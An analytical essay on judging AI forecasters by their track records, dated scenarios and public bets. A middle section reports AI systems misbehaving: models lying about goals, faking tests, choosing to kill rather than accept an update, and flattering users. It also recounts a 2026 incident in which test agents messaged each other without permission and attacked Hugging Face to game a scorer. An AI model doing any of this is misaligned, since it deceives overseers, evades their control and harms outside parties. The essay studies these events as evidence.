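Eli Tyre, another commenter, pointed out that Yudkowsky had only asked a question. If the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he wasn't predicting anything, and everybody would probably have forgotten about it. A third commenter thought the prediction was too safe to earn much credit, and gave an 80% chance that the date would drop by five years again within the next three years. He later reported that the forecasters' date for general AI was June 2036 in July 2022, July 2043 that September, and March 2038 some time afterwards. A forecast that can jump seven years in two months is likely to drop by five sooner or later, whether or not anyone has an insight.

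Rob Bensinger thought critics were holding only one side to this standard. He argued that Yudkowsky had said Metaculus was wrong about one question, and that a physicist could say the same about a physics question without being a good forecaster in general. Bensinger added that Yudkowsky hadn't seen a long list of successful predictions from Christiano either, even though Christiano claimed to be good at forecasting near-term AI. Christiano called this unreasonable because Yudkowsky's remark about people being caught flatfooted was itself a claim about who forecasts better.

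Bensinger is right that Hanson, Christiano and nearly everyone else in this dispute fail to meet the four conditions. A reviewer who praised Jotto999's post also thought it focused too much on Yudkowsky. But the two sides didn't behave in quite the same way, because Christiano was offering to put numbers on almost any question Yudkowsky chose. The conditions apply most naturally to people who say they have forecast better than others, since someone who only offers an argument can let people judge the argument.

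Another objection is that the conditions would exclude some real foresight. Suppose someone said in 1970 that future progress would come more from computers than from rockets. She would have been right, but any single criterion might have missed what she meant. Jotto999 suggested that she could have registered several forecasts, covering what share of the economy each industry would reach, how fast computing power would grow compared with the distance rockets travel, and how many people would own a computer compared with how many would have flown in a rocket. If nearly all of these had come true, it would have been hard to attribute the result to the wording of any one of them.

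A month after Jotto999's post, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel published an unfavourable review of Yudkowsky's past predictions. He gave examples of dramatic predictions about technology, from different stages of Yudkowsky's career, that turned out wrong or now look overconfident. As a young man, for instance, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to kill everyone within about a decade unless someone prevented it, and he devoted himself to preventing it. Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other established researchers.

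Garfinkel used the examples that came to mind first. He had planned to say that beliefs of this kind guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage, but he doubted he could defend this and didn't want to spend the time on a full count. So he labelled the examples cherry-picked and didn't claim they were typical. He later said that not explaining how he chose them was a significant oversight, and that he might drop one of them. His list has the same weakness as an admirer's list of successes. It can show that Yudkowsky has sometimes been badly overconfident, but not how often.

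Richard Ngo replied that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that those with cleaner records have often made no big claims. He thought Yudkowsky had been early and right about something very important, that AI risk deserved serious attention. Garfinkel didn't dispute that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker. But the first person to notice a danger may still be bad at estimating how great the risk is, and an outsider who already takes AI risk seriously wants to know whether it is closer to 5% or 99%.

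### Three forecasts with dates on them

Some people have published dated forecasts and later graded them. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, posted a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. For most items, he predicted that the event would happen no earlier than a certain year, by a certain year, or both.

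Brooks grades his own predictions, and readers can compare each year's scorecard with the original list. He has little freedom in interpreting the dates, but more in interpreting the descriptions of what would happen. He predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would generally agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, the method of training large neural networks. In his review of 2023, he decided that large language models were the next big thing and that his prediction had come true. But language models are a product of deep learning, so a stricter grader could have left the question open until 2027. Readers also have to decide whether a taxi counts as driverless if remote staff help it when it gets stuck.

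His format favours sceptics in quiet years, because a prediction that something won't happen before 2040 remains unrefuted every year that it doesn't happen. He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether he was 60% or 99% sure, or how much a miss should count against him.

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, from August 2021, is a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. More than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he expected chatbots to become popular and companies to build much larger models. In the story, AI reaches expert level at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but a Meta system was already beating most human players in 2022. Other predictions are harder to judge, such as that AI propaganda would become powerful and that the internet would split along political lines.

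The story came without probabilities or a judge, so anyone who grades it must first decide which sentences are forecasts and which are only vivid detail. A friendly grader can choose to score the passages about chatbots, and a hostile one those about propaganda. But unlike a remark at a party, the full text still exists, so other people can check what each grader left out.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander, published *AI 2027*. It is another dated scenario, but with many more numbers, such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. Early in 2026 the authors compared these with what had happened and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later said it was "more like 75%".

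The difference matters a lot for the rest of the scenario, where AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take about 35 months and happen around March 2028. At 75%, it would take about 31 months and happen around November 2027.

The authors had fixed their numbers in public, so they had much less freedom than the people who scored the 2008 debate. But they still had to choose which quantities to include, how to measure pace, and how to average the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scenario has a company's revenue growing from $10 billion to $40 billion in a year, and it actually reaches $25 billion. In dollars, the company has covered half of the predicted increase. In doublings, it has covered

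log₂(25 / 10) / log₂(40 / 10) ≈ 66%

Both are reasonable ways to measure pace, and a grader who chooses between them after seeing the revenue can make the forecast look better or worse. Publishing the formula with the scenario would have removed that choice.

A pace of 65% or 75% also doesn't show whether *AI 2027* was a good forecast, because there was no rival forecast to compare it with. A sceptic who had predicted 30% of the scenario's pace in April 2025 would now look less accurate than *AI 2027*, and one who had predicted 70% would look more accurate. Hanson's second requirement in 2008 was that somebody else forecast the same items, and a sceptic could still do so for the part of the scenario that hasn't happened yet.

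## Whether the misbehaviour of recent AI systems was predicted

*AI 2027* mostly forecasts what AI systems will be able to do. Yudkowsky and Soares say less about capabilities, but they claim that recent events fit their view of how AIs behave. They think training gives an AI strange drives that nobody intended, which happen to produce helpful behaviour in ordinary conditions but may not in unusual ones.

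### Six cases from 2025

*Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists six kinds of misbehaviour that it describes as "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts":

- In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware.
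- In an invented scenario, nine out of ten models chose to kill a person rather than accept an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding tasks by faking tests.
- xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots fed some users' delusions, to the point of psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares compiled this list after the events, so their claim is retrospective. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are rare and "distinctly human", since Hitler, for example, was a real person. S.K. objects that Grok changed because an xAI employee had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that hardly any human would respond to that instruction by playing Hitler. Barnett and colleagues are discussing what Grok said, which came from human history, while S.K. is discussing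 what triggered it, which is nothing like what makes a person antisemitic. The supplement has better examples of strangeness further down the same page, such as a model playing Minecraft that repeatedly walled other players into a small box to protect them from threats.

Even if the drives were shown to be human, the AIs might still be hard to make safe. S.K. points out that it might be no easier than stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that alien drives are a real concern, but argues that they are less worrying in AIs of intermediate ability, mainly because developers don't need to give such AIs long-term goals that would still be safe if pursued to extremes.

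Developers often train coding models by rewarding programs that pass tests, so anyone who thinks models learn whatever training rewards should have expected some cheating on the coding tasks. Anyone who thinks AIs have human drives should have expected it too, because students cheat. Suppose, with invented figures, that such cheating had an 80% chance under the alien-drives theory, 70% under the human-drives theory, and 40% under the view that AIs are easy to make nice. The cheating would then favour alien drives over easy niceness by 2 to 1, but over human drives by only 1.14 to 1.

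The delusions are harder to explain for anyone who thinks it is easy to make an AI nice. Chatbots readily say that encouraging a psychotic person is harmful, yet some of them did it hours into a conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares call this early evidence that an AI can know what friendly behaviour is without acting on it. But a company that rewards a chatbot for pleasing users should expect it to agree with deluded ones, even if it has no alien drives. The supplement considers a drive for user satisfaction but calls a more peculiar mixture likelier. Researchers could compare the two explanations by training copies of a model with more and less weight on users' ratings. If pleasing users is the cause, the copies with less weight should feed fewer delusions. The theory of a peculiar mixture doesn't predict how the copies would differ, so either result would give it little support.

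### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It meant to keep the *agents*, AI programs that work through long tasks on their own, from reaching the internet or each other. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got into its systems and obtained some private data.

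OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four patterns of behaviour: the agents cheated for higher scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

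OpenAI gave two outside organisations access to the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. Many already had the right answer but thought the scorer would reject it because of how they had got it. According to OpenAI, its scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Another investigator, Ajeya Cotra, had helped Yudkowsky and Christiano look for bets in 2021. The investigators studied only one week of activity, and to read the transcripts they relied heavily on AI tools, which often made mistakes.

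Whether this behaviour was rare depends on which agents are counted. The attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but 58% of those that used the message board. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a forum post, says that none of the agents told a human. Among 1,200 people, somebody probably would have. However, one research model produced nearly all the activity, so this was closer to one person making the same decision many times than to 1,200 people each deciding separately. Not every agent went along. Some left the board, and one called what it saw there "clearly unethical".

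The attack was one of many incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### What people had said beforehand

The closest thing to a preregistered prediction is Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* (2025), which he published alongside *AI 2027*. It describes six kinds of goals that a future AI might acquire and gives guesses about how likely each is. One possibility, that the AI wants to score highly on whatever measure its training used, fits the agents of July 2026 well. But the guesses are about Agent-3, a fictional system that does the work of human research engineers ten times faster, so a grader would have to decide whether OpenAI's model was comparable. The grader would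 also need a rule for telling which goal a model has.

*AI 2027* made qualitative predictions with dates. It predicted that by late 2025, incidents in public use as extreme as those of 2023–24, when Google's Gemini told a user to die, would have stopped. A hostile grader could count Grok's "MechaHitler" period in 2025 as a miss. In January 2027 of the scenario, a safety team discovers that a model could hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection, but the scenario leaves open whether it would "want" to. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during a test half a year before that date, but this is a different feat from surviving independently. S.K. quotes the goals forecast to point out that seriously distorted goals appear in Agent-3 and its successor. If the July attack by OpenAI's agents is a sign of such goals, they appeared earlier than the scenario predicted.

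Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement also came before the attack, since Barnett and colleagues quoted it in November 2025. In it, they advise readers to watch AIs in "strange and high-pressure environments" to learn what they will pursue. A hacking test with impossible tasks is such an environment, and the agents did misbehave in it, so the prediction succeeded, although it was qualitative and had no date or probability. But Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI's real aims are probably too peculiar for anyone to guess, and the agents were apparently aiming for a pass mark. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced it. Someone who had watched that run could have guessed roughly what the model would do. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that chasing a score is only the visible behaviour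 and that the drive behind it may still be strange.

The optimists' statements were qualitative too. Barnett and colleagues wrote that language models had become "dramatically more controllable" between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept finding and patching problems. They expected this to continue as AIs became able to resist control in some circumstances. They also named *reward hacking* (cheating to get a higher score) as one of the most plausible future risks. This is the kind of behaviour that led to the attack, though they did not mention its scale.

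Barnett and colleagues' confidence in finding and patching problems looks worse. An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. But after the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the same test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. Barnett and colleagues could cite this as evidence of control, while Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the safeguards hide a remaining drive.

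The strongest claims of foresight came after the attack. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander called it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in unintended ways, and cited *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote. But Platformer quotes another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought that LessWrong readers would have dismissed the same events in a story as "too on the nose". Both can be right, because it was easy to expect a model to cheat on a hacking test by hacking, but much harder to expect hundreds of agents to organise themselves to do it while the company missed the signs.

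Some people may have expected it without any theory of AI motives. According to a comment on *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace*, an OpenAI employee told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Anyone who knew about those incidents could have forecast another by assuming they would continue.

### How much the attack favours either view

Suppose someone had asked in 2025 whether, before the end of 2026, an AI agent being tested at a leading company would break into another organisation's systems to get a better score. A pessimist who expected visible misbehaviour whenever safeguards were removed might have said 40%. But some pessimists expected AIs to look well-behaved for years, and they might have said 15%. For example, genericmodel wrote in *genericmodel’s Shortform* that it was "priced in" that current training methods would work for quite a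 while.

An optimist who expected steadily better control might have said 10%. One who expected models to cheat in tests without the usual safeguards might have said 30%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on which version of each view the outsider uses:

| | Optimist expected better control (10%) | Optimist expected cheating in tests (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist expected early misbehaviour (40%) | 4 to 1 for the pessimist | 1.3 to 1 for the pessimist |
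| Pessimist expected good behaviour for years (15%) | 1.5 to 1 for the pessimist | 2 to 1 for the optimist |

Both camps had published remarks that fit either of their versions. An outsider should therefore ask which version she would have used if there had been no attack. If she counts the attack as 4 to 1 evidence for the pessimist, she should have been ready to count a period without one as 1.5 to 1 evidence (0.90 / 0.60) for the optimist.

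The ratio also depends on what people think the attack tested. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whom Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, suspected that OpenAI hadn't given some of the models any training in safe behaviour. If so, the attack is weak evidence about whether such training works. Shlegeris warned worried people that they might look foolish if they claimed too much and more evidence came out.

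Alexander thinks the economist Tyler Cowen took comfort from how little harm the attack did, and criticises him for it. He likens Cowen to a cancer patient who stops worrying because the first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison assumes that the danger will grow, which is part of the dispute. But Yudkowsky and Soares, like the optimists, expect early AIs to be too weak to kill everyone, so a mild first incident is little evidence for either view over the other.

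### People who changed their minds

Alexander found it hard to understand why the attack changed people's opinions, since he thought it should have been a "bog-standard" expectation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", although he had long known the arguments about AI risk.

These reactions don't show who had predicted the attack. With the table's ratio of 4 to 1, someone who was already 95% sure of the pessimist's view moves to about 98.7%, while someone who started at 10% moves to about 31%. The first person can say that the attack didn't surprise her and the second that it shook her, even if both would have given it the same probability beforehand.

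*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes someone more like the second person. Its anonymous author, who works for an AI safety organisation, had put the chance of catastrophe at 5–15% and had scoffed at the idea that an AI under evaluation in a laboratory would decide to break out. After the attack, the author considered serious loss of control the default outcome unless society responded. The author gives no new percentage and admits that the old one was mostly a matter of mood. Part of the change concerned OpenAI, whose conduct seemed more reckless than the author had thought possible.

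Daniel Kokotajlo found reason for hope in the aftermath, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. Alexander reckons the letter raised Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points. That estimate depends on what people do as well as on how AIs behave, so it can rise even when AIs behave badly.

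The researcher known as Davidad had become more optimistic because of the AIs themselves. StationLM's *Alignment with Awakening* briefly reports that he lowered his probability of catastrophe to 5% and thought methods for making AIs safe were working better than expected. One of the models that impressed him was Claude Opus 4, an early version of which is the first item on Yudkowsky and Soares's list.

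## Bets on AI capabilities that were made, lost or declined

Hardly any of the people who saw the Hugging Face attack as confirming their view had staked anything on it. Others, such as Yudkowsky and Christiano with the olympiad, have bet on what AI would be able to do, and they had to agree beforehand on what would count as winning. But someone can win a bet and still be wrong about the larger question behind it, and the best-known example is a bet about metals.

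### Five metals

In October 1980 the economist Julian Simon made a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich and two of Ehrlich's colleagues. Ehrlich expected population growth to make resources scarcer and more expensive, while Simon expected people to find new supplies and substitutes. Ehrlich's side chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the basket's inflation-adjusted price rose over ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, they would pay him. All five metals became cheaper after inflation, and in 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

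Economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later found that Ehrlich would have won the bet over most ten-year periods of the past century. Simon was lucky to start in 1980, when metals were unusually expensive.

Ehrlich didn't change his mind about scarcity. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including a warmer planet and less cropland per person. Simon refused because he had predicted that people's lives would improve, and these trends didn't measure that. He compared it to predicting faster runners and being offered a bet on the condition of the track.

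### A chess match and a Turing test

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Other researchers joined in later. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* records that Levy won in Toronto in 1978 against the program CHESS 4.7. The score was 3.5 to 1.5, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*.

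Levy's longer forecast did worse. In 1973 he was tempted to speculate that no program would earn his own title, International Master, before the end of the century. But according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, machines beat two respected grandmasters, who rank above International Masters, in 1989. An outsider who trusted Levy's judgement of computer chess because he won his bet in 1978 would have been misled about the next decade.

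In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the futurist Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules of the bet. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by typed message, for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

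These rules prevented an early dispute. In 2014 some people claimed that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) notes that the chatbot had taken a different test from the one in the bet, and that Kurzweil found it lacking. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. By October 2025, forecasters on a Metaculus question written by Barnett (2020) gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance of winning.

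If Kurzweil wins, the result would support his view that machines reach human level by 2029, but it wouldn't show whether such machines are dangerous. If Kapor wins, the result would also fit Yudkowsky's view, since Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to pass a rigorous Turing test before the world ended.

### Two of seven feats

In April 2022 a LessWrong post argued that there was more than a 30% chance of AI reaching extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two of the three authors of the later Mechanize essay, thought this strongly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven feats:

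- scoring above 80% on every subject in the MMLU test
- scoring above 90% on the MATH benchmark without a calculator
- solving more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, at the first attempt
- winning gold at the mathematics olympiad
- training a single model with hardware time worth $1 billion, or with more than 10³⁰ operations
- washing dishes and putting them away at about human speed without breaking any
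- driving a Tesla with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They bet that no more than one of these would happen by the start of 2026. A user called Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500. In a second bet, with a 2030 deadline, Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500.

The "no more than one" rule was riskier than it looks. Suppose the seven feats are independent and each has probability *p*. The chance of at most one is

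(1 − *p*)⁷ + 7*p*(1 − *p*)⁶

which is 58% if *p* is 20% but only 33% if *p* is 30%. At even odds, Barnett and Besiroglu needed *p* to be below about 23%.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, and both paid. An early 2025 copy of *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* shows that traders on the prediction market Manifold still gave the pair an 8% chance of winning the 2026 bet.

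In a retrospective, Barnett said he was shocked at how badly he had chosen the feats. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult, but when he finally downloaded the problems, he estimated that about 80% needed only routine calculation. The previous best score of 6.9% had also come from GPT-2, an old and fairly small model. The computing power used to train the largest models had been doubling every six months, and if that continued, the $1 billion condition would easily be met. He still thought he had been right about the dishes. Three years after the offer, another reader noted that the benchmark and mathematics feats had all happened, while the robot and Tesla feats had not.

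Only two people accepted the offer, although many LessWrong users said they expected AGI soon. One reader wondered whether there was a gap between "actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs". But there were good reasons to decline. Helm-Burger's bet made sense only for someone at least 75% sure that two feats would happen by 2030, whereas the LessWrong post had given a different claim a 30% probability. He could earn 33% on his stake over nearly eight years, or less than 4% a year, and one critic pointed out that an index fund would probably pay more. Money would also be worth little if AI had already taken over.

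The list didn't fit some people's fears either. One commenter said AGI might rule every country on earth without being able to wash dishes. The original post, which its author soon retracted, described a hypothetical AI that was extraordinary at software but not much better than existing systems at modelling the physical world.

### Caplan's exams

In January 2023 Barnett took the other side, betting that AI would progress quickly. His opponent, the economist Bryan Caplan, had won all 24 of his settled bets, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. ChatGPT had just earned a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and that he saw no good reason to think AI was an exception.

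Caplan would give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029, and Barnett would win if it got an A on at least five. Each man bet $500, and Barnett paid his in advance. If Barnett thought an exam was flawed or the grading was unfair, he could appeal to another economist.

Two months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm. This was an A and would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of the six exams in 2029 had a 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As would have been

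(6 + 1) / 2⁶ ≈ 11%

So he had started with roughly an 89% chance of winning, by his own forecast. He now gave himself 10–15%.

Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his blog post with the answers. To check, he gave it an exam from a new course, for which no earlier exams existed. GPT-4 got the highest score, and Caplan called it "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

Before GPT-4 came out, one of Caplan's readers pointed out a weakness in his rule, which was that someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint may be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that transforms the world. Caplan's 24 wins were therefore poor evidence that he could recognise such a technology. Another reader doubted that exam results were a good guide to how useful AI would be at work.

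### Pictures and proofs

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 about image generators, which at the time often drew the right objects but mixed up how they went together. Alexander listed five scenes, one of them a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. He would win if a model could draw at least three of the scenes correctly by June 2025, with ten attempts at each.

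Three months later he declared victory, but readers disputed his grading and he withdrew the claim. In 2025 he tried a newer model from OpenAI and claimed victory again. His *Open Thread 390* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, called this a "straw man" because it didn't fully engage with the arguments against those methods. The bet tested whether better models would learn to combine objects correctly, but not whether they would become reliable in the wider sense that Marcus cares about.

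In 2023 a LessWrong user named Kelvin bet Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, $500 that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to judge any dispute. An AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, Kelvin argued that once AI could beat people at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything fundamental. He wrote that if he lost, he would think that superintelligence was further away and that progress depended more on better search methods than on larger models.

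His readers disagreed about what a win would mean, so two people who both expected gold could draw opposite conclusions about the danger. One thought that only a modest gap separated olympiad problems from the research needed to transform the world. Another thought engineers could build a superb mathematician that was incompetent at most other things, just as AlphaGo's successor was incompetent outside Go. He said that skills like this had often developed without general intelligence, which was partly why he wasn't very worried about AI.

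### Offers to Musk, Alexander and Burja

In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. Gary Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet, with tests that included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and other people raised the stake to $500,000. In 2024, after Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, Marcus offered $1 million. Musk doesn't appear to have answered either offer in public, so his reasons are unknown. He may have objected to the terms, or he may have decided that a sum trivial to him wasn't worth the time needed to argue over criteria.

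Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, negotiated a bet with Marcus at the end of 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Some tasks are modest, such as following the plot of a new film. Three are much harder: writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and making discoveries on the level of a Nobel Prize. Since AI can fail only two tasks, Brundage needs it to do at least one of these three, so AI might have become very capable even if he narrowly loses.

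In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a bet that the American economy would stay roughly normal until February 2029. In a passage Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer says he chose the economy because people can't "move the goalposts" with official statistics as they can with terms like AGI. DeBoer would lose if any one of many conditions failed. The conditions listed in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* include unemployment of no more than 18% and at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 in the labour force.

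Alexander balked, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), but this brief summary is weak evidence of his reasons. Some readers complained that the 18% unemployment threshold was so high that deBoer could hardly lose on it. DeBoer replied that unemployment had reached about 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it very hard to set thresholds that another such crisis wouldn't trigger.

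Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, and Manifold's traders gave him 61%. Kling nevertheless rejected deBoer's scepticism because he thought many or all of the thresholds would be crossed within six to eight years. The two could see three normal years and still disagree about the following decade, so it is hard to infer anything from Alexander's refusal to bet.

In another public offer, *A bet for Samo Burja*, an AI safety researcher staked $1,000 against Burja's $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. Burja, an analyst of institutions, had said on a podcast that he would bet on 20 to 50 years. He doesn't seem to have replied.

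### Bets on a boom, a crash or both

In the largest of these bets, made in August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). MacAskill's side wins if official figures show that, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier.

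The word "highest" rules out recoveries from a slump. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and rose to 98 a year later, it would have grown by about 15%, but MacAskill's side wouldn't win because 98 is below the old peak. Under another clause, only humans count as people, even if official statistics start to include AIs.

Fast growth would count against Moll's view of the economy. But in 2021 Yudkowsky forecast growth of about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. If he still expected that, he would be on Moll's side of the bet.

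Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, covers a longer period. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half that level. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. A fourfold rise over twenty years requires growth of about 7.2% a year. Karnofsky believes he would have lost this bet in every previous twenty-year period. He expects drastic change but hasn't decided whether it will be good or bad, so he wanted to win either way.

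The bet therefore can't distinguish optimists from pessimists about AI. Suppose an optimist gives a 20% chance to the fourfold rise and 1% to the halving, while a pessimist gives 11% and 10%. Both give Karnofsky a 21% chance of winning. If they had bet on the two outcomes separately, a fourfold rise would favour the optimist by 20 to 11, and a halving would favour the pessimist by 10 to 1.

Remmelt Ellen has argued that nobody could keep AGI under control, yet he bet Marcus Abramovitch that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Ellen pays $5,000 if it doesn't and receives $25,000 if it does. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash as at least two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion. Ellen looks very likely to lose.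 Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's data-centre revenue had reached $89 billion in a single quarter. An outsider can't judge from this whether anyone could control AGI.

### What the odds reveal

A bet's stakes determine how confident each side must be to expect a profit. If the side that expects large changes from AI stakes *a* against *b*, it must think its chance of winning is above *a*/(*a* + *b*).

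| Claim | Stakes for and against | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| A program beats Levy by 1978 | £500 to £500 | 50% |
| Two of seven feats by 2026 | $500 to $500 | 50% |
| Two of seven feats by 2030 | $1,500 to $500 | 75% |
| As on Caplan's exams by 2029 | $500 to $500 | 50% |
| Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 to $2,000 | 91% |
| AGI within five years (offer to Burja) | $1,000 to $100 | 91% |
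| World output quadruples or halves by 2044 | $1,000 to $5,000 | 17% |
| US output per person jumps 15% by 2033 | $60,000 to $240,000 | 20% |

These figures are only limits. MacAskill probably gave a 15% jump in the American economy more than a 20% chance, and Moll less. If the jump happens, the likelihood ratio could be about 1.7 (if they gave it 25% and 15%) or 30 (if they gave it 60% and 2%). Even the limits aren't certain, because some people accept poor odds for publicity or to help a charity.

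In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (2025), Vasco Grilo agrees to pay Manheim $2,000 if American unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027, and otherwise receives $1,000. One reader made a similar complaint about this bet, saying that Grilo would have accepted worse terms and that odds midway between the two men's probabilities would have been more informative. Another thought a recession unrelated to AI could decide the bet. Publishing both probabilities alongside the stakes would have addressed the first complaint.

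### What losing changed

Caplan changed his mind more about AI's abilities than about its effects. After GPT-4's first A, he admitted that his base rates had been misleading. But when he later bet with Karnofsky, he still expected AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. GPT-4's exam results are compatible with that, since a machine can pass an economics exam long before companies reorganise their work around it. Neither man in the exam bet was especially worried about catastrophe. Caplan (2017) had called Yudkowsky's fear of unfriendly AI "fanciful" when the two bet on the end of the world. Barnett has put the chance that all intelligent life dies out this century at about 1%, though if AIs count as intelligent life, humans could die out without that happening.

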